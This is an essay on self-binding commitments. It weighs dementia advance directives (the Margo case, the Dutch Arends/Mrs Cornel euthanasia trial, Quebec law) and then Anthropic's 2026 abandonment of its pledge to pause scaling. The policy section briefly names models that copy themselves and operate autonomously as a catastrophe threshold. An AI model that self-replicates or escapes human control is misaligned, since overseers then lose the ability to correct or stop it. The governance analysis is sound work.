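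Hawkins adds that anything good for a person must be good for her at some particular time. Margo is enjoying her life, and nothing suggests she would welcome death at any point between catching pneumonia and dying of it. So dying is not good for her, unless it would spare her suffering later. Hawkins finds it very odd to reply that a well-shaped life is good for Margo, but at no particular time. She thinks even a woman who wants her life to be an unbroken series of ever greater successes gets what she wants at a definite moment, just before she dies, when nothing more can go wrong. When that moment comes for Margo, she will no longer care about the shape of her life.

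It would not be good for Margo to die, then, but doctors may owe her more than what is good for her.

Suppose nurses dress a retired judge as a clown because it makes both him and them laugh. He enjoys it, so on Hawkins's principle it is hard to see how this is bad for him at the time, but many people would think the nurses are wronging him. Ignoring a directive might wrong a patient in the same way. Hawkins takes no position on this and says her argument is only about well-being. If she is right, Dworkin can no longer say the directive also serves Margo's good, and anyone who withholds the antibiotics has to justify it by Margo's right to decide.

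Byers questions whether dementia can damage the life that came before it. She discusses the legal scholar Norman Cantor, who wants people to be able to decide in advance to refuse even food and water once their dementia reaches a stage they have specified. He cares a great deal about how others will remember his personality, and thinks dementia would "soil" it. Other people also care about what they leave behind, and *Dementia Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2026) proposes making legacy central to end-of-life planning.

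According to Byers, some discoveries do reduce the value of the past. A woman who learns that her partner has led a double life for decades finds that their life together was never what she thought. Dementia reveals nothing of this kind. If Margo was a good friend and did her work well, that remains true however her life ends.

This is a good reply to Cantor and McMahan, but Byers notes that Dworkin does not put the point as strongly as they do. He can largely accept the reply, because a bad last chapter makes a novel worse even if the earlier chapters are as good as before. Byers takes a further reply from the philosopher David Velleman, who argues that what is good for someone at a given moment has its own value, which her view of her whole life does not automatically override. Byers would not let the doctors assume that Margo's happiness is worth little or adds nothing to her life as a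 whole, though she does not claim that a patient's present happiness must always prevail over her directive.

### Following the patient's authentic preferences

Carter proposes that people deciding for a patient should ask only what she authentically prefers. This account of authenticity comes from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a preference as authentic if the person would not deeply reject it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Margo cannot reflect in this way, so someone has to do it for her, using what she says and does as evidence.

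Carter imagines Margo as she is now, with only the ability to reflect added. The then-self is a poor guide because she did not know what living with dementia would be like. Since Margo is consistently happy, Carter thinks this reflective Margo would be much more likely to reject the directive than her present contentment, so Margo should have the antibiotics.

Carter treats temporary states differently from Margo's dementia. A man with a drinking problem gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and asks her not to return it. She can refuse him during a craving because he will probably disown the craving once it passes. Doctors can likewise refuse a delirious Jehovah's Witness who begs for blood, unless he had already been questioning his faith. Because Margo's dementia will not pass, Carter sees no point in asking what she would think without it.

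Directives would still be useful. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation partly because it often breaks ribs and rarely works on frail people. Her happiness does not suggest that she has stopped minding pain, so doctors should respect the refusal. If she had refused a treatment because it would probably leave her incontinent, they should check whether incontinence seems to bother her now. Carter therefore wants people to discuss the reasons for their instructions when they plan their care. In *Still There*, Carter admits that such decisions are not easy and that the infrastructure to support them is largely missing.

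This is practical advice, but the test behind it is open to question. Carter refuses to imagine Margo without dementia because that will never happen, but Margo will never regain the ability to reflect either. If she did, she might worry again about how her life will end. Carter accepts this but sets it aside because nothing in Margo's present behaviour shows such a worry. In practice, decision-makers would follow the now-self whenever they can tell what she wants, and use the directive when they cannot. That may be a good policy, but it needs a better defence than imagining a Margo who can reflect only on what she already feels.

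### Nobody to endorse the decision later

Margo's case combines both grounds for self-binding. Like Ulysses at the mast, she has lost the use of her reason, since she cannot weigh a treatment against the alternative. But Ulysses still wants what he wanted before the song. Margo may no longer hold her then-self's standards, and she is not making a mistake when she enjoys her morning. In this respect she is more like the Russian in middle age, although, unlike him, she cannot explain what she now cares about.

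Margo also differs from Ulysses because she will never recover and be able to say whether it was right to bind her. Ulysses can thank his crew once the ship has passed the sirens, and many people with bipolar disorder can look back on an episode and say what they wish others had done. Margo will die if the doctors withhold the antibiotics, and will go on living with dementia if they give them to her.

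Dworkin would say that this makes no difference. He thinks the deranged Witness's later regret only confirms that he had not changed his mind while still competent. Permanently unconscious patients can never endorse their directives either, and few people think this is a reason to ignore the directives. But following an unconscious patient's directive does not take away anything she is enjoying.

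Later thanks can be poor evidence, as Schelling saw in the case of Ahab. But a person who recovers also lives to benefit from the bond she suffered under. Ulysses strains at the ropes and later sees his wife again. Margo would lose everything she now enjoys, and no later Margo would get anything in return. The only possible benefit is to her life as a whole, or to her then-self's control over it, and that benefit would have to be enough to justify her death.

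### Bacon for someone who has always kept kosher

Margo's incompetence does not by itself settle whether her then-self should decide, as a less serious case shows. The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) describes a Jewish woman with dementia who used to keep strictly kosher but now badly wants to eat bacon, and may even feel that it is incredibly important to try it before she dies. The article argues that carers should refuse, because keeping kosher was part of a lifelong moral and religious identity. Vegetarian for Life's *Loss of capacity and requests for meat* similarly expects carers to think twice before offering a bacon roll to a rabbi with dementia, even if refusing upsets him, and asks them to respect a lifelong vegetarian's beliefs in the same way.

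The woman's incompetence does not by itself justify following her former wishes. It may mean that her present request does not settle the matter, but carers then need another basis for deciding. When a patient has never been competent, they go by what is good for her now. They need a further reason to go by what this woman used to want. Dworkin's argument from precedent autonomy does not supply one, because she never decided what carers should feed her if she developed dementia, so only his argument from critical interests applies to her.

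Suppose another woman left her family's religion on principle and wrote a directive telling carers never to let her take part in it again. She now has dementia and wants to light candles on Friday evenings because it calms her. She is just as incompetent as the woman who wants bacon, and her earlier conviction was just as firm. If incompetence were enough to give the then-self authority, carers would have to take her candles away. Many people who would refuse the bacon would surely let her keep the candles. Some of them may do so because they approve of religious observance, much as Tobia's readers seem to have been influenced by whether they approved of a change.

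The burden on the patient also matters. If the first woman would be happy with beef that tastes like bacon, carers should offer her that, since it respects her old commitment and deprives her of almost nothing. If she cries every morning because she wants real bacon, refusing her is harder to justify. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a hypothetical woman who once rejected pain relief because of her commitments, but has forgotten them and is now confused, frightened and in pain. The post argues that refusing her relief would be indefensible, and that the same reasoning applies to life-prolonging treatment.

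Margo's then-self has a stronger claim than the woman who kept kosher, because Margo made a decision about this very situation and her decision concerned how her life would end. But Margo would lose every pleasure she has left, while the other woman would lose only bacon. Margo's incompetence explains why she cannot revoke the directive, but the doctors still need a reason to let her die.

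## Dutch and Quebec law on old directives and present wishes

In April 2016, the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a seventy-four-year-old woman with severe dementia. The woman could no longer ask for this, but had done so in a directive while she was competent. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, give her the pseudonym Mrs Cornel. Her directive went further than Margo's imaginary one, which only refused treatment. Unlike Margo, she was not happy. Arends became the first doctor to stand trial under the Dutch Euthanasia Act of 2002, and the case reached the Supreme Court in April 2020.

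### What Mrs Cornel asked for

Mrs Cornel's symptoms began in 2007, and doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in 2012. Two of her brothers had already died of it, and her mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home, which had been traumatic to watch. Soon after the diagnosis, Mrs Cornel wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still more or less competent. She definitely did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia. In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right". She also added that she trusted she would receive euthanasia "at my request" once her life had become bad enough (quoted in Pijnakker, 2022, *In vertrouwen*).

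Taken literally, this makes the directive pointless, because someone who can still ask for herself does not need one. She probably worded it this way because a geriatrician had told her and her husband that euthanasia was possible only while she was competent. This was legally wrong, although the Royal Dutch Medical Association then expected patients to confirm their requests. She also bound herself more explicitly than most people do, by signing a standard form accepting that a doctor might act on her request even though she might have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

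She seemed less sure as the disease progressed. She told her family doctor that she wanted to die if she had to enter a nursing home, but when the doctor asked how she was, she always said she was fine. At home she would say that she wanted to die and then add, "But not now." Eventually she no longer knew what euthanasia was. When the doctor explained it, she thought it went too far, but when she heard she might have to go into a nursing home, she said, "OK, perhaps then."

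She entered the nursing home in March 2016, against her will. She had been a teacher, and she gave the other residents tasks as if they were her pupils. When they ignored her she became distraught, and she hit and bit staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She did not recognize herself in the mirror. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die, but Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far.

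Arends consulted two independent doctors, the nursing team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably. On the morning of 22 April, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, so that she would not panic or resist. Mrs Cornel was still half awake 45 minutes later, and Arends injected a second dose. According to the Ministerie van VWS's *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2020), a letter to parliament from the health and justice ministers, she seemed startled and pulled away when Arends inserted the drip. She then tried to sit up as the lethal drugs went in, and her family laid her back and held her. Arends wrote in her report that the patient had resisted, but later said that the movement could equally have been a shock reaction. An anaesthetist judged it a reflex.

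### Who has the last word?

Dutch doctors must report euthanasia to one of five regional review committees (the RTE). The committee found against Arends on two grounds. It thought the directive could mean either that Mrs Cornel wanted to die on entering a nursing home or that she wanted to die only if she asked at the time, so Arends could not be certain that Mrs Cornel had made a request. It also thought Arends had gone too far by sedating her secretly and by continuing when she reacted. The committee reasoned that a patient who cannot decide about euthanasia may still be able to decide whether she wants a needle in her arm.

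Pijnakker objects that a small child will also struggle against a needle without rejecting the treatment. The comparison is fair as far as the movement goes. But doctors vaccinate a struggling child because the vaccine is good for the child, and part of the disagreement here is whether death was good for Mrs Cornel.

A medical tribunal reprimanded Arends, and an appeal tribunal reduced this to a warning. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) explains that concerns about the case were mainly about the wording of the directive. But the public prosecutor thought the wording was clear enough. Mrs Cornel had wanted to choose an earlier moment if she could, and to die in any case once she had to enter a nursing home.

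The prosecutor argued that Arends should have checked whether Mrs Cornel still wanted to die. In his view, the person with dementia has the last word, even over the directive she wrote when competent. If she expresses a wish to live, a doctor must respect it, whether or not she understands what she is revoking and even if it prolongs her suffering. On this view, only a wish to die requires competence to be valid. He asked the court to convict Arends of murder without punishing her.

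Nobody can correct a mistaken death, which is a good reason to treat the two wishes differently. But the prosecutor's rule would have made Mrs Cornel's directive useless for much of the period she wrote it for. A frightened patient who no longer understands the question may well say no, just as Ulysses would beg for release whether or not the Sirens' meadow was safe.

The district court in The Hague cleared Arends in September 2019. It held that Mrs Cornel could still form words but no longer understood their meaning, so she could not coherently express a will. Arends therefore did not have to ask her for confirmation or treat her contradictory remarks as a reason to stop. If the court was right, her statements, twenty times a day, that she wanted to die were not requests either, though they could still be evidence of how miserable she was.

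The prosecutors did not appeal, but they had the legal questions brought before the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad) in a procedure that could not affect Arends. The court upheld her acquittal, according to the English summary of its judgment (Hoge Raad, 2020). It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the patient specifically asked for euthanasia in that situation. The doctor may interpret the request in light of what else is known about the patient's intentions, and may sedate the patient beforehand if unpredictable behavior is likely.

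The court also said that a patient's words or behaviour can rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she described. The Ministerie van VWS explains that an incompetent patient's protests cannot count as withdrawing her request, but they can be evidence that she is not in the situation she had in mind or is not suffering unbearably. A patient can withdraw her directive for as long as she is competent, and after that doctors have to treat what she says as a symptom to interpret. Withdrawal and evidence are hard to tell apart in practice, and in the same letter the ministers say that doctors must not proceed if a patient's behaviour shows that she no longer wants what she wrote. In *A qualitative focus group study on legal experts’ views regarding euthanasia requests*, Dutch legal experts disagreed about whether a patient's present expressions should take precedence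 over her directive.

### Was she someone else?

Wijsbek and Nys defend the Supreme Court's decision by answering three objections to directives like Mrs Cornel's. One objection is that the directive belonged to somebody else. They accept that she was no longer the same person, and doubt that she was a person at all, because she had lost so much of her memory, rationality and ability to act on intentions. But she was still the same human being, and they think that is what matters. Her family and doctors were worried about what had happened to her, and she had written the directive out of concern for the same individual.

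This seems right about whose directive it was, but they concede more than they need to because they use a simplified version of Parfit's theory that requires strong connectedness. His fuller account requires only continuity, so Mrs Cornel could have remained the same person at least until her links from one day to the next broke down.

Their answer also does not settle how much say she should have had over her later life. A woman of eighty is the same human being she was at eight, but nobody would hold her to what she wanted then. Wijsbek and Nys need another reason why the directive should bind her, and they look for it in what she could foresee and in the values she held.

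### Could she know what it would be like?

People who become disabled often find their lives much better than they had expected. Someone may think that needing a wheelchair would be intolerable, but then discover new interests and change her mind about what matters. Researchers call this change in how people judge their condition a response shift. The philosopher Emily Walsh thinks something similar can happen with dementia. Someone who now despises the idea of spending her days watching *Teletubbies*, a TV programme for toddlers, may enjoy it once she has dementia. Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, meaning that it changes the standards by which people judge it, so a directive may rest on a mistake about what life with dementia will be like.

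Wijsbek and Nys reply that people are less ignorant than this suggests. Healthy people can talk to relatives in the early stages of dementia and observe those in the later stages, so they should know that some patients are happy but many are not. Mrs Cornel had seen dementia in her own family, and her prediction was accurate.

That answers the objection in her case, but she had unusually good evidence, and one accurate prediction does not show that others are reliable. She may also have been partly lucky, since her brothers and mother could have been miserable while she was content. A directive is safer if doctors check whether its prediction came true before they act on it, as Dutch law requires.

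Wijsbek and Nys also point out that expected suffering is not always the main reason for writing a directive. Some people are more afraid of losing their memory and no longer recognizing those they love. Wijsbek and Nys quote Govert den Hartogh, who would find no comfort in the thought of being happy with the *Teletubbies* and says that happiness would be the "culmination" of the horror. Like Hawkins's Rupina, he is not making a prediction that could prove false.

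Their most ambitious reply is that people with severe dementia cannot adapt as wheelchair users can, because they no longer have the mental ability to take stock of their lives and revise their values. Den Hartogh contrasts dementia with the conversion of Saul, who persecuted Christians and then became the apostle Paul. Paul gave up Saul's values, so they no longer determine what is good for him, but a patient with dementia has not given up hers. Den Hartogh concludes that her values still apply to her, because they have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

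If he is right, dementia is much closer to a foreseen loss of reason than to a foreseen change of values, and Mrs Cornel resembles Ulysses more than she resembles the Russian. But someone can stop holding a value without ever rejecting it. A sleeping woman still holds her values partly because she will act on them when she wakes, and Mrs Cornel was never going to regain the ability to act on hers. People can also get used to things without reconsidering anything. Someone who moves next to a railway may stop noticing the trains, and a patient who once dreaded the nursing home may likewise stop minding it. She has not decided that life there is worthwhile, but she no longer suffers from it.

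People also have years between diagnosis and severe dementia in which they can change their minds while still competent. When Mrs Cornel told her family doctor that she was fine, she may have been adapting to her illness, putting off a frightening decision, or beginning to forget what she was afraid of. She could have withdrawn the directive in 2015, when her doctor still thought her competent, but she updated it instead.

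### Did she have the authority to decide?

Even if Mrs Cornel was the same individual and knew what was coming, it still has to be shown that her earlier wishes should prevail over her later ones. Wijsbek and Nys agree with Dworkin that people keep their critical interests after they become unable to think about them. But they do not accept his whole position, because they distinguish between letting a patient die and killing her.

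They hold that doctors who treat a patient despite her earlier refusal violate her autonomy, but doctors who decline to end her life do not. Nobody has a right to be killed, in their view, since that would give doctors a duty to kill. So they would respect Margo's refusal of antibiotics, but a doctor asked to kill a contented Margo would face what they call "a painful dilemma". The then-self might find this distinction frustrating, since she wants the same thing from both directives. The distinction depends on what other people may refuse to do, and has little to do with which self knows best. The friend who promised to hand over the deed to a house could likewise have declined to take part at the start.

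Wijsbek and Nys also argue that pleasant experiences do not give a patient an interest in staying alive unless she made them part of her critical interests while she could. This is hard to accept. They agree that pleasant experiences are better for her than unpleasant ones while she lives. If this month's pleasures are good for her, it is unclear why next month's would not be, even if she cannot imagine next month. Hawkins and Dresser would both say that a contented patient has a great deal to lose.

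Mrs Cornel had much less to lose. Wijsbek and Nys conclude that death served both her critical interests, because she had asked for it, and her experiential interests, because it ended her suffering. This is a strong defence of what Arends did, but it depends on someone else judging her interests for her. She never agreed to die when Arends asked her, and Wijsbek and Nys admit that they sympathise with people appalled that a doctor would kill a conscious woman who did not know it was about to happen.

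### The contented patient in Dutch law

Dutch law protects a patient like Margo by requiring that she be suffering unbearably at the time of euthanasia. RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the review committees' annual report, explains that the suffering can come from a physical illness or from being in the situation she described in advance as unbearable. In the second case, her consistent behaviour has to show that she is suffering from that situation. If someone wrote that she wanted to die when she no longer recognized her children, and she now greets them cheerfully as strangers, a doctor may not act on her directive.

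Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, which advises doctors and handles requests that other doctors find too difficult, describes a real case of this kind in *2025 in beeld*. A nursing-home doctor called the centre because a patient's children were pressing him to carry out her directive. They said she had never wanted to live like this. The doctor could see no present suffering and told the adviser that she was lying comfortably in bed. The adviser supported his decision to refuse.

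In another case from 2025, however, the committee approved the decision to end a woman's life. The woman, who was in her sixties, had written her directive six years before her death, a year after her Alzheimer's diagnosis, and had discussed it several times with her family doctor. Six months before she died, she entered a closed ward under a court order. She wandered the corridors searching for something she could not find, crying out and weeping, and medication did not calm her. A doctor from the centre visited her six times over two months, read her care notes, and talked to her carers and family. The doctor saw nothing in her words or behaviour to suggest that she did not want to die.

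A doctor may refuse euthanasia even when the patient is suffering. The woman on the closed ward had to turn to the centre because her own specialist would not perform it on patients who were no longer competent. Some doctors are also unsure what the law requires. Under the Euthanasia Act, the usual conditions apply to written requests "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (2025), eight of nine medical experts thought this wording too unclear for doctors to use in practice, but only five of nine legal experts agreed. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026), which examined fourteen real cases, found that decisions took account of the patient's earlier wishes, what she expressed now, the suffering that others could observe and whether the people around her agreed.

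Such cases are very rare. The RTE received 10,341 reports of euthanasia in 2025. Of these, 499 concerned patients with dementia, and all but seven of these patients could still decide for themselves. The RTE judged eleven cases of incompetent patients that year, four of which it had received in 2024. The seven cases reported in 2025 were about one in 1,500 of all reports. Doctors had reported about two such cases a year between 2012 and the Supreme Court's ruling.

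From these numbers, most people with dementia seem to avoid the conflict by asking for euthanasia while they are competent, so nobody has to choose between an old directive and present wishes. Mrs Cornel instead kept saying "not now" until she could no longer say when she wanted it. Some of those who ask early probably die sooner than they would like, because they cannot rely on a doctor to act later.

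### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024, under its Act Respecting End-of-Life Care. To make one, an adult must be competent and already have a serious and incurable illness that will make her incompetent. In the Netherlands, anyone aged sixteen or over who is competent to decide can write a directive, even in perfect health (RTE, *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*). Someone in Quebec who fears dementia must therefore wait for a diagnosis before making a request. She then knows which disease she has and can ask her doctor how it usually develops, though she has not experienced its last stage.

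She writes the request with the help of a doctor or a specialized nurse practitioner. She has to describe in detail the symptoms that will count as her consent once she can no longer give it, and a professional must be able to observe them. For example, she might list needing help with all her personal care, or no longer recognizing her husband. A phrase like "when I deem the time is right" would not meet this condition, and somebody helping Mrs Cornel would probably have told her so.

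Quebec also requires more than those symptoms. When the time comes, a professional must have reason to believe that the patient has lasting and unbearable physical or psychological suffering that cannot be relieved by any means she would find tolerable. As in the Netherlands, a contented patient cannot receive euthanasia just because she once thought her present life would be degrading.

The two systems differ more over what happens if the patient resists. In Quebec, the professional must respect a refusal she expresses at the time, even though she is no longer competent. Someone still has to decide whether pulling her arm away from a needle is a refusal or a reflex. But Mrs Cornel's reply that euthanasia would be going too far might well have stopped it in Quebec, whereas Dutch doctors could conclude that she did not understand what she was saying.

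The Dutch committees' figure of eleven is a count of deaths. A count of advance requests in Quebec would not be comparable, because a request may never be carried out.

Both systems let the then-self consent to euthanasia for a now-self who can no longer consent, but only if the now-self is suffering. This gives Mrs Cornel much of what she wanted but gives den Hartogh very little, since he objects to living with dementia even if he enjoys it, and no doctor in either place may end his life on that ground. A request for euthanasia therefore fails if the now-self is content, and in Quebec it also fails if she refuses. Neither rule protects Margo if her then-self refused antibiotics rather than requesting euthanasia, because her doctors would be declining to save her life, not ending it.

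## Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

A company that writes instructions for its later self can still rewrite them, unlike Mrs Cornel, who lost the power to rewrite her directive when she lost her competence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published such instructions in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy included the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

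### What the company promised

The policy covered catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. Level 3, the first above the models of the time, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) well enough that hackers without government backing would probably fail to steal them.

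Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop while staff analysed the danger. If a model turned out to have already passed the next level, executives would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

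Anthropic foresaw that rivals' dangerous models could be used to excuse its own, so a footnote on how to measure risk excluded other companies' language models from the background danger. Anthropic did allow itself to loosen the restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

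The board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. Nobody else had to agree. By Elster's definition, the pledge removed no option but made one harder to choose, as when a smoker tells her friends that she has quit.

### What took its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the level 3 safeguards it already had.

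It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public. For example, it aimed to build an internal system that would find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

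The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, the company still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

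| Question | 2023 policy (version 1.0) | Current policy (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards are not ready? | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic delays if it has a clear lead or all its rivals have strong safeguards; otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause |
| What if rivals are less careful? | This is no excuse, except in an extreme emergency | This is a reason not to promise to pause alone |
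| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The board, in consultation with the Trust |

The two situations leave out the one Anthropic expects, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic can still pause in that situation, as it made explicit in an April 2026 update, but it has not promised to.

### The argument about the mast

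Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a long post the day it came out. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He began working at Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her.

Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had always seen the policy as a first attempt that would need revising. In his view, a rigid commitment helps prevent later mistakes if the company has predicted the future well, but otherwise it gets in the way of doing the right thing. Because AI changes so quickly, a company can end up "bound to things that aren't actually good for safety".

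One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy "binds them to a mast". The critic had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI. Employees disputed that Anthropic had ever promised this, but said that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The critic exempted Karnofsky, whose remarks had been consistent.

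Another critic accepted that people had expected revisions, but only to adjust safeguards as the company learned more. This critic thought that dropping the link between danger and pausing broke a promise people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky answered that major projects often change beyond recognition and that he would never have agreed to limit changes to the details. He guessed that the complaint about reliance had some truth to it, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised them what.

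Karnofsky's general point about rigid commitments is right, and it marks a difference between Anthropic and Homer's Ulysses. Circe told Ulysses where the sirens were and what they would do, so he knew what he needed the rope for. Anthropic made its 2023 pledge to guard against dangers that nobody had seen yet. That is a reason to write a good exception into the pledge, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge when it did. Its leaders may have judged badly under pressure, come to value different things, or learned something. It is also possible that the pledge never bound the company much.

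### Did money and competition bend its judgment?

Suppose Anthropic's leaders want to avoid a catastrophe as much as they did in 2023, but misjudge the danger because they would lose so much by pausing. This would be a loss of reason in the same sense as the drinker's, and the pledge would have been meant for this situation. We would expect such leaders to relax their rules whenever a rule was about to require a large sacrifice. Private records would be better evidence if they showed the leaders admitting that a pause was necessary and then looking for a way around it.

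There is some evidence of the first kind. In May 2025, the same month it put its level 3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement that level 3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That may well be correct, but a company will accept such an argument more easily when it finds the requirement hard to meet.

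The pledge was also about to become harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 came out two weeks later. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risks, and crossing higher ones would have required much more. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps of several years.

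The people who made the decision also had money at stake. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Months before the listing, one critic was astonished that people wrote at such length about the revision without mentioning what Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stood to gain. Their financial stake gave them a motive, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

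Karnofsky gives the most direct evidence of pressure. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which he thought could badly damage the company and do the public little good. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

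The old policy had a serious flaw, because a binding commitment can make people less honest about the danger it is meant to protect against. A man who has to hand over his car keys whenever he admits to being drunk has a good reason to say he is sober. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic can be more candid in its new risk reports because a bad result no longer has such drastic consequences.

But the same account counts against the revision. If the consequences of a pause could distort how staff assessed a model, they could also distort how staff assessed the policy that required the pause. The drinker could let a friend decide whether he is drunk, and Anthropic could likewise have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still an experiment and that few suitable reviewers are free of ties to the company. Anthropic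 currently requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for it.

Anthropic's main argument for the change also depends on a belief that its leaders have reason to find attractive. The company argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the pace. Suppose that everything depends on who first builds a very powerful model. Anthropic has a 60% chance of being first if it continues and a 20% chance if it pauses. A rival's model would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's would have a 5% chance without the missing safeguards and a 1% chance with them. The total risk is then

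0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9% if Anthropic continues, and

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 15% = 12.2% if it pauses.

On these numbers, Anthropic should continue. But if its model without the safeguards has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, continuing brings the total risk to 13.2%, and it should pause. So the argument works only if Anthropic's models are a good deal safer than its rivals' even without safeguards it once considered necessary, and most companies would like to believe that about their own models.

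The decision was made slowly, which counts against this reading. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and Anthropic published its reasons. That does not look like a drunk person's decision to drive. However, competitive pressure does not wear off overnight as drink does, and a year of discussion among people who are all under it may not correct for it. Anthropic's leaders may never get the chance to review the decision free of that pressure.

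Anthropic's other choices under pressure do not settle the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it is a short-term disadvantage and sometimes does not. We have no record of how the board discussed the change, and we do not know whether directors with no money at stake would have made the same decision.

### Did its leaders come to value something else?

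People who think clearly can also drop a pledge because they no longer care about what it protected, as in the Russian's case. The best evidence that this happened at Anthropic would be if its leaders now rejected the old standard even for a world in which every company followed it.

Anthropic's values do not seem to have changed. It still recommends strict safeguards to the whole industry and still promises to wait for them if it has a clear lead. A good test of whether the Russian had changed his values was to ask him whether his neighbour should give away his own land. Anthropic's position amounts to saying that every developer, itself included, should adopt strict safeguards, but that it will not promise to adopt them first.

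Anthropic has kept to this answer since. In June 2026, it called for a way to pause AI development if systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that it also warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire. In November, Dario Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

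Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic's theory of how to do good "remains the same". This is only weak evidence that the company's values have not changed, because people whose values have drifted may sincerely believe that they have not. Amodei considers pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

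Anthropic's moral view may also have changed. In the 2023 footnote, it treated the danger from its own models as its responsibility, whatever others did. In version 3.0, it wrote that what matters from society's point of view is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". The first view could be that one must not impose a grave risk on others, even if someone else will impose it anyway, and the second that one should do whatever makes the total risk smallest. People disagree about this without any loss of reason, and no test of a model's abilities can settle it.

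However, the footnote also gave a practical reason, which was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its writers may always have cared about the total risk and thought that a firm rule would reduce it. One critic of the revision argues that a cautious developer following the new reasoning stops being cautious if it responds to a reckless one by moving just as fast. Anthropic would answer that it still takes more precautions at the same speed, which might be true for a while.

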